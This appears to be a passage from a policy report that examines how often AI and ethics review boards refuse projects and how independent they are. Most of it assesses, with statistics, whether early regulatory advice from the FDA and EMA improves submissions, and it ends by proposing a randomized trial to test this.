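In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals that the institute wanted to fund. It sent back 16 (39%): all six of the large grants and ten of the 35 small ones. Three of the small ones needed more than one further round. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, research plans that left out affected people, harmful secondary uses, and unrepresentative data. In the end it supported all 41.

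Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey, 15 (58%) said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all 26 were willing to go through it again. The first figure is more interesting because it concerns the research itself, but it is self-reported, and the respondents were answering colleagues who ran the process and would review their future grants.

The panel's power over funding probably explains why applicants took part, but the panel did not have to refuse any of the 41 proposals. The 95% upper bound on the refusal rate is about 7%, so a panel that would refuse one proposal in 20 on average could easily have refused none that year. The review also came early, while applicants could still change their plans.

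### How often do boards refuse?

| Reviewer | Cases reviewed | Sent back | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | No published count | No published count | No published count |
| Microsoft, generative AI reviews | Nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026 | No published count | No published count |
| Microsoft, Sensitive Uses | More than 1,900 since 2019 | No published count | Individual examples only |
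| US federal agencies | No government-wide count | No published count | No published count |
| Stanford Health Care | 6 by 2024 | No published count | No published count; 2 went ahead |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | 41 in the first year | 16 | 0 |

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) counted just over 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024. The latest figure is nearly twice that, or about ten cases per working day. Many must be routine updates, and without a breakdown by outcome, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers examine the difficult ones closely.

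Microsoft has refused some projects. In 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said it had turned down a Californian police force that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports a later statement that the company had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. These few examples don't show how often it refuses projects.

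OpenAI's committee of directors is even less open. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a delay until the company met certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

A low refusal rate would not prove that a board is weak, because teams that expect a refusal may drop or fix a project first, just as companies withdraw applications that the FDA is about to reject. A more useful figure would be how often leaders released a product against the reviewers' advice. OpenAI documents its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so it could publish that number without revealing anything about a particular model.

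### Can employees judge their employer?

Reviewers inside a company can see everything, ask the engineers directly and answer within days, while the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months. But they may own company shares, they know the launch date, and their next promotion may depend on people whose product they have delayed. Even without being threatened, a reviewer who expects to lose an argument with the chief executive may not start it.

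One remedy is to let the reviewers report to the board of directors. Directors can stop a product, since they can dismiss the chief executive, but they meet only occasionally and depend on managers for most of their information. The Indian test shows that directors cannot use this power effectively when nobody informs them. The reviewers would need to send their advice directly to the directors and management at the same time. Anthropic comes close, since its directors receive the internal feedback along with the decision. It also shares the complete report with at least 200 employees, any of whom can anonymously report a breach of the policy.

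Outside reviewers have less to lose than employees, but the company generally chooses them and controls what they see. If they only advise, the company can also ignore them. In 2022, an ethics board of outside experts at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted eight to four against even a limited trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced plans to develop such a drone anyway. Nine board members publicly resigned, and Axon paused the project.

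The publicity stopped the plan, at least for a time, after the vote had failed to. That is a good argument for letting reviewers publish their dissent. But engineers may tell a reviewer less if they expect to read about it later, and some details of a dangerous model should stay secret. A company could reduce both problems by publishing only the fact that a reviewer disagreed, the general reason, and the leaders' decision.

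Some executives would object to giving reviewers any veto, because reviewers whose only job is to prevent harm have little reason to consider how a delay hurts customers, while a chief executive has to answer for both. The objection is partly right, especially for low-risk products. For the most dangerous products, a reasonable compromise is to let the chief executive overrule the reviewers only in writing, with immediate notice to the directors and a few days' wait before release. The chief executive would then have to explain the decision while the directors could still reverse it.

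A person who wants to know whether a particular board can say no could ask:

- Who appoints the reviewers, who can remove them, and do they own shares in the company?
- If they object, does the launch stop automatically, or does someone have to stop it?
- Can a trial with real users begin before the review, as it did in India?
- Do they see the full test results, and can they order another test?
- Who outside management learns that leaders have overruled them, and how soon?
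- What was the last release that they delayed or refused, and what changed as a result?

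## Testing whether advice improves submissions

Most people on both sides of a Pre-Submission seem to believe that early advice leads to better evidence. This is hard to test because companies choose whether to ask for advice, whether to follow it and whether to file at all. Those that do all three may have been likely to succeed anyway.

### What to count

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Deficiencies per submission | Reviewers can split one problem into three or combine three into one, and a gap in the label counts as much as a biased test set |
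| Review cycles | Most 510(k)s take one or two, so the average can stay flat even if the evidence changes a lot |
| Approval at the first attempt | The rate can rise without any change in the evidence |
| Ratings by specialists who don't know who received advice | Good writing may sway them, and they need many hours for each file |
| Recalls after approval | They are rare, may come years later and depend on how many people use the product |

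Approval rates are the easiest figures to get and to misread. Suppose 60 of every 100 applications succeed at the first attempt, and the rate rises to 70% after a regulator starts offering advice. Ten more companies may have run good studies. Alternatively, 14 companies that would have failed may have learned this early and never filed, leaving 60 successes among 86 applications. Or the reviewers, having agreed to the study plans themselves, may have passed ten submissions that they would once have refused.

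The advice is meant to produce better studies. It is also useful when companies drop out early, since this saves everyone time, but it doesn't improve the evidence for the products that remain. Lenient reviewing is harmful. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator has to count every company that planned to file, including those that didn't, and have someone other than the reviewers judge the evidence.

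### Strong applicants may ask more often

Suppose 200 companies plan to file. A hundred are strong, with experienced staff and good data, and 80% of them succeed. The other hundred are weak, and 40% of them succeed. Seventy of the strong companies and 30 of the weak ones ask for advice, but the advice has no effect.

| | Strong companies | Weak companies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for advice | 56 of 70 succeed | 12 of 30 succeed | 68% |
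| Did not ask | 24 of 30 succeed | 28 of 70 succeed | 52% |

Useless advice appears to raise the success rate by 16 percentage points, and the gap would pass the usual test of statistical significance. The gap disappears if companies are compared only with others of similar strength, but an evaluator has to be able to tell strong companies from weak ones. Records show a company's size and past approvals, but not whether its engineers privately doubt their own data.

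Selection can also hide a real benefit. If 30 strong companies and 70 weak ones ask for advice, and the advice still has no effect, the advised group succeeds only 52% of the time and the companies that don't ask succeed 68% of the time. If the advice instead raised each advised company's chances by 16 points, both groups would succeed 68% of the time, and the advice would appear to have no effect.

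### The TAP pilot

The FDA gives device makers its most intensive advice through its Total Product Life Cycle Advisory Program, or TAP. The program is open to makers of "breakthrough" devices, which may treat or diagnose a serious condition much better than existing products. Each company gets an FDA adviser and frequent contact with reviewers, starting before its main study. The adviser also arranges meetings with insurers, doctors' societies and patient groups.

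The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Advisory Program (TAP) Pilot Assessment* (2025) covers 95 companies, which had 1,240 contacts with the agency, or about 13 each. Eagle Hill Consulting, which evaluated the pilot for the FDA between October 2023 and August 2025, surveyed participants twice, interviewed some of them, sat in on 82 meetings and checked whether the FDA met its deadlines. Companies liked the programme, and 96% said they now understood better what evidence the FDA expects, while 93% said it had improved their strategic decisions.

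Submission quality was one of the pilot's goals, but the consultants wrote that they were "not yet able to directly measure" it. That is understandable, since about half of the companies had joined within the past year and few devices would have been ready to file. Instead, the consultants measured how confident companies were of winning authorisation. The headline figure of 96% includes companies that were only "slightly confident".

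The consultants also reported that confidence had grown, because 64% of the companies that answered both surveys were at least as confident of success at the first attempt in 2025 as in 2024. The other 36% or so had become less confident. This could be a good sign, because a company that learns its planned trial is inadequate should lose some confidence. Since good advice could either raise or lower confidence, a change in confidence can't show whether the advice works.

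One company in the program had planned studies that follow new patients. After learning from the FDA that old records might be enough, it expected to file more than a year sooner. The FDA assessment presents this as a benefit, and it may well be one if the new studies would have added little. But the company saved time by producing less evidence, so savings like this do not prove that submissions improved.

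The assessment has no comparison group, because the plan for collecting its data, FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle Advisory Program Pilot*, included surveys of participating companies and the outside organisations that met them, but not of similar companies outside the programme. The plan also notes that nobody consulted a statistician. The assessment compares TAP's written feedback, which typically took 14 to 40 days, with the 70 days for ordinary requests, but warns that the two aren't fully comparable because TAP has fewer devices and more staff time for each.

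According to FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle Advisory Program (TAP)*, the pilot had 115 devices by March 25, 2026, and was due to open to more device types in May. As they reach review, FDA will be able to count their deficiencies and approvals. But companies volunteered for TAP, so a high success rate among them would raise the same doubt as the 68% in the example above.

### European drug companies that asked, and those that listened

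The European Medicines Agency gives drug companies scientific advice on their planned trials. In *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (2015), agency researchers Hofer, Jakobsson, Zafiropoulos and colleagues examined 232 applications with outcomes from 2008 to 2012 and separated companies that followed the advice from those that only obtained it. They judged whether a company had followed the advice on three aspects of its main trials: the primary measure of benefit, the comparison treatment, and the statistical methods.

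| Applications | Number | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant advice | 89 | 62 (70%) |
| Relevant advice | 143 | 106 (74%) |
| – followed it | 88 | 74 (84%) |
| – did not follow it | 30 | 13 (43%) |
| – could not be assessed | 25 | 19 (76%) |

Obtaining advice made little visible difference. The gap between 74% and 70% is compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of 16. Among applications decided between 2004 and 2007, the odds of approval were also almost equal for companies that had and hadn't received advice.

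Companies that followed the advice succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 43% for those that ignored it. This 41-point gap is not a reliable measure of the value of following advice, because companies that ignored it also did far worse than those that never asked, 70% of which succeeded. Ignored advice cannot have damaged a company's trial, so either the companies that ignored it had weaker products or fewer resources to begin with, or the agency held their refusal against them.

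A company's resources probably affect both whether it follows advice and whether it wins approval. In the 2004–2007 applications, 84% of large companies that received advice followed it, but only 25% of small ones did, and large companies were also more likely to win approval. Following advice still predicted success after the analysts allowed for company size. But size is a crude measure of resources, because two companies with the same number of employees can differ greatly in money and skill.

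Applications that followed the advice also drew fewer major objections during the assessment, an average of 5.16 against 9.58 for those that did not. Better trial design, such as a different primary measure of benefit, should mainly reduce objections about whether the drug works. But well over half of the gap comes from objections about manufacturing quality and laboratory or animal studies, which averaged 1.64 for companies that followed the advice and 4.25 for those that did not. Some of these companies may also have followed advice on manufacturing, but the more natural reading is that companies that follow advice tend to be better at everything.

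The best evidence in favour of the advice comes from tracking the trial designs. The agency's advisers considered 79 of 118 designs unacceptable when companies first presented them. Companies fixed 50 of these, and 43 of the 50 (86%) later succeeded, compared with only 12 of the 29 (41%) left unfixed. The fixed designs succeeded about as often as the 38 that were acceptable from the start and stayed that way, of which 32 (84%) succeeded. This is what we would expect if the advisers had found real faults.

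Even this evidence has a weakness, because the same agency gave the advice and judged the application. The agency could reject a trial only because it ignored the advice, even if the advice was bad. The Pharma Letter's *Scientific advice leads to stronger applications from industry, says EMA* (2015) adds that the analysts were EMA staff and members of the working party that gives the advice. A panel from another regulator could have graded the original and revised designs without knowing which was which.

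Timing seems to matter too. Companies followed the advice for 70 of 90 products when they received it before their main trials, but for only 18 of 28 when the trials were already under way. Changing a running trial is expensive and sometimes impossible. Yet *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (Regnstrom, 2017) reports that 56% of requests in 2016 concerned drugs in phase III, when companies usually run their main trials, though some of those requests may have come before the trial started.

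### The FDA's added meetings for new drugs

In October 2012 the FDA changed its review of new drugs by adding a discussion with the company halfway through and a meeting near the end, and by giving reviewers two more months. Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of the Program for Enhanced Review Transparency and Communication* (2016) compared 171 applications under the new system with 219 from the five years before. The share approved in the first review cycle rose from 54.8% to 79.5%, far more than chance would explain.

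The yearly figures make the change look much less dramatic:

| Fiscal year of application | Approved in first cycle |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 40% |
| 2009 | 43% |
| 2010 | 59% |
| 2011 | 64% |
| 2012 | 73% |
| *New meetings begin* | |
| 2013 | 71% |
| 2014 | 86% |
| 2015 | 80% |

The rate had been rising by more than eight points a year before the meetings existed, and it fell slightly in the year they began. The difference between the two periods' averages therefore includes improvement that happened before the meetings. The rate went higher in 2014 and 2015, and the meetings may have contributed, but so may whatever had been raising it since 2008. The later group also contained more priority drugs, which succeed more often, although this accounts for only about three of the 25 points.

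These meetings took place after the company had filed, so they could not have improved the original trials. They could help a company fix a problem before the deadline instead of going through a second cycle, and the extra two months gave it more time to do so. This help is valuable because, under the old system, the median company whose ordinary (non-priority) application the FDA turned down took more than ten months to resubmit. But first-cycle results under the two systems are not directly comparable, because the first cycle was extended from ten months to 12, and Eastern Research Group says the data were insufficient to compare the quality of the original submissions.

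First-cycle approval may have become less common since the evaluation, though the newer figures may cover a different mix of drugs. The FDA reports that 77% of priority applications and 56% of standard ones filed in fiscal 2023 were approved in the first cycle, compared with 90% and 70% in the evaluation.

The evaluators could not test whether meetings before filing helped, because almost every company had one. When someone had written a summary of what the two sides agreed at the meeting, 88% of applications succeeded, compared with 72% of the rest. The evaluators doubted that the summaries caused the difference, and suggested that they were a sign of good communication in general or that the link was a coincidence.

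### Older studies of earlier advice

Booz Allen Hamilton (2006) looked at advice that came early enough to change a drug's main trials. Of 46 products whose makers had met the FDA at the end of phase II, before those trials, 52% won approval in the first review cycle, compared with 29% of the others. However, the study covered only 77 applications, too few for statistical tests, and success rates differed almost as much by experience. Companies with an earlier FDA approval succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 30% for newcomers. If experienced companies were also more likely to hold the meeting, their experience could explain much of the 23-point gap.

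The files also show that when the FDA and the company had identified a key problem before filing, 71% of applications still had not resolved it by the FDA's first decision. Some companies may have misunderstood how serious the problem was. Others may have decided to take the risk, and more meetings would not help a company that already knows what is wrong and files anyway.

Booz Allen's analysts also rated how well the FDA and each company communicated. All 18 applications with "ineffective" communication failed to win approval in the first cycle, while 13 of the 15 with "effective" communication succeeded. The analysts worked from files that included the outcome, so this difference may overstate the effect of good communication. A three-week delay in answering a question could seem worse to an analyst who knew the drug had failed.

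One evaluation did try to measure quality against a comparison group. In a pilot under a 2002 law, companies could send complete sections of a drug application early and get the FDA's comments within six months. The *Independent Evaluation of the FDA's Continuous Marketing Application Pilot 1* (2006) used the number of problems reviewers found and the number of amendments that delayed the decision as rough indicators of quality. Neither differed much between products in the pilot and similar ones outside it.

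That result is weak evidence against early review, because the groups were tiny. Seven of ten pilot products succeeded at the first attempt. FDA's *CMA Final Report Part III* adds that at least three of eight comparison products had also received early review, which would have made any effect harder to see. The evaluators examined the ten pilot products individually and found a clear benefit for only one, whose maker had sent its manufacturing section four months early and had time to correct it. The three that failed had not shown that the drug worked, a problem that comments on a finished section could not have fixed.

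### No comparable study of devices or AI

No published study appears to link Pre-Submissions to the outcomes of medical device submissions, and none appears to test the effect of advice on AI submissions alone. Outsiders would struggle to run such a study without seeing the failed submissions. For *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, the FDA supplied only basic totals for rejected and withdrawn applications. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* compares how long AI devices authorised in 2024 took to win authorisation, by route, specialty and country. A study of authorised devices alone can show which successful companies were quick, but not whether advice made success more likely.

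The FDA has records of both advice requests and submission outcomes and could link them. It could then publish success rates for companies that did and did not ask for advice, broken down by office and by whether the company was new or experienced, counting both withdrawn and refused submissions as failures. This would cost little and would rule out the most obvious errors, but only random selection can remove differences that the records don't capture.

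### A trial that would settle it

A regulator could offer extra advice by lottery. Every company would keep its right to an ordinary Pre-Submission, and the winners would also get, say, three detailed discussions of their study plan. The trial would work like this:

1. *Enrol companies before their main studies begin.* Advice that comes later can change only the write-up.
2. *Draw lots.* With enough companies, the two groups will have about the same mix of strong and weak ones, including differences that nobody can measure.
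3. *Keep the roles apart.* The people who give the extra advice do not review the submission, and the reviewers do not know who received it.
4. *Have outside specialists rate the evidence as first submitted,* before any deficiency letter has led the company to improve it.
5. *Count every company in the group it was drawn into,* even if it declined the advice or never filed.
6. *Follow the products for several years after approval.*

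Keeping reviewers unaware of the extra sessions would take some work, because a 510(k) has to list earlier requests for advice. Someone outside the review team would have to remove the references to the sessions. Companies would also have to avoid mentioning them in meetings, and some would mention them by accident.

The fifth rule prevents the selection problem from returning. If 70 of 100 companies accept the offer, those 70 are probably better organised than the 30 that decline, so comparing only the 70 with the control group would bring back the bias that the lottery removed.

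Polished writing could still mislead the raters, so they could work from a standard extract (where the patients came from, how the company established the right answers, what it decided in advance and what it found) instead of the company's own prose. With AI products, unlike drugs, the evaluators could also run every finished product on the same hidden set of scans, from hospitals that no applicant had used. If the stroke company reports a sensitivity of 90% and its product reaches 83% on the hidden scans, the submission overstated the product's performance on those scans by seven percentage points. Good advice should shrink that gap, while advice on presentation would not change it.

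The results would show which explanation is right. If approvals rise but the ratings and the gap do not change, companies have learned to present their evidence better or reviewers have become more lenient. If fewer companies file and the rest submit evidence of the same quality as before, the advice has served as an early warning to those that did not file. If the ratings rise and the gap shrinks, the advice has improved the evidence.

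The trial would need about 750 products to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 55% in the share of submissions that receive a deficiency letter. If only 70% of the companies accepted the offer, the average effect would shrink from ten percentage points to seven, and the trial would need about 1,500 products. Detecting a fall from 6% to 3% in the share of devices recalled would also take about 1,500. Ratings on a numerical scale carry more information than a yes-or-no outcome, so 350 products would be enough to detect a moderate improvement of 0.3 standard deviations. The FDA authorised 794 AI devices from 2023 to 2025, so a trial limited to AI could enrol 350 in about two years if two-thirds of the companies agreed to join.

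*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials of how AI affects the people who use it, recommends that new causal claims rest on results that chance would produce less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. That would raise the number of products needed in this trial from 750 to about 1,260. The paper also warns about effects that spread from one group to the other. Here that would probably happen through regulatory consultants, who may learn something from a client that receives extra advice and pass it on to one that doesn't. The organisers could put all of a consultant's clients in the same group, but the trial would then need to be somewhat larger.

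**Staff time.** The best available figures come from two FDA drug pilots. The early-review pilot took 190 to 360 extra hours of staff time per application, and a companion pilot with regular meetings throughout development would have taken over 500 hours if every planned meeting had gone ahead. At 500 hours each, advising 175 companies would take 87,500 hours, or about 49 people working for a year. Three focused discussions might take 50 hours per company, or about five people for a year. If two raters each spent 20 hours per submission, rating 350 submissions would add 14,000 hours, or about eight more people. This is a lot of work for an agency short of reviewers, but the FDA already spends many staff hours on advice without knowing how much it helps.

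When more companies apply to TAP than it can take, a lottery would be at least as fair as the current system and would create a comparison group at almost no cost. TAP already rations its places, with a yearly limit and a first-come, first-served rule that favours companies with staff who watch for the opening date. Some companies would object that a competitor got more help by luck. The FDA could exempt a few devices for patients with no other treatment and offer their makers the advice directly. It could also promise companies that lose the draw a place for their next product.

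Too few companies make the largest AI models for such a trial, but one company could run a smaller version on its own safety cases. If a case has 20 sub-claims, outside specialists could criticise ten of them, chosen at random, while the authors are still planning the tests. Other specialists would later grade the evidence for all 20 without knowing which ten had received early criticism. The authors would probably apply some of the lessons to the other ten, so the comparison would tend to understate the benefit. A clear answer would require several safety cases, and the company would have to agree beforehand to publish the result.
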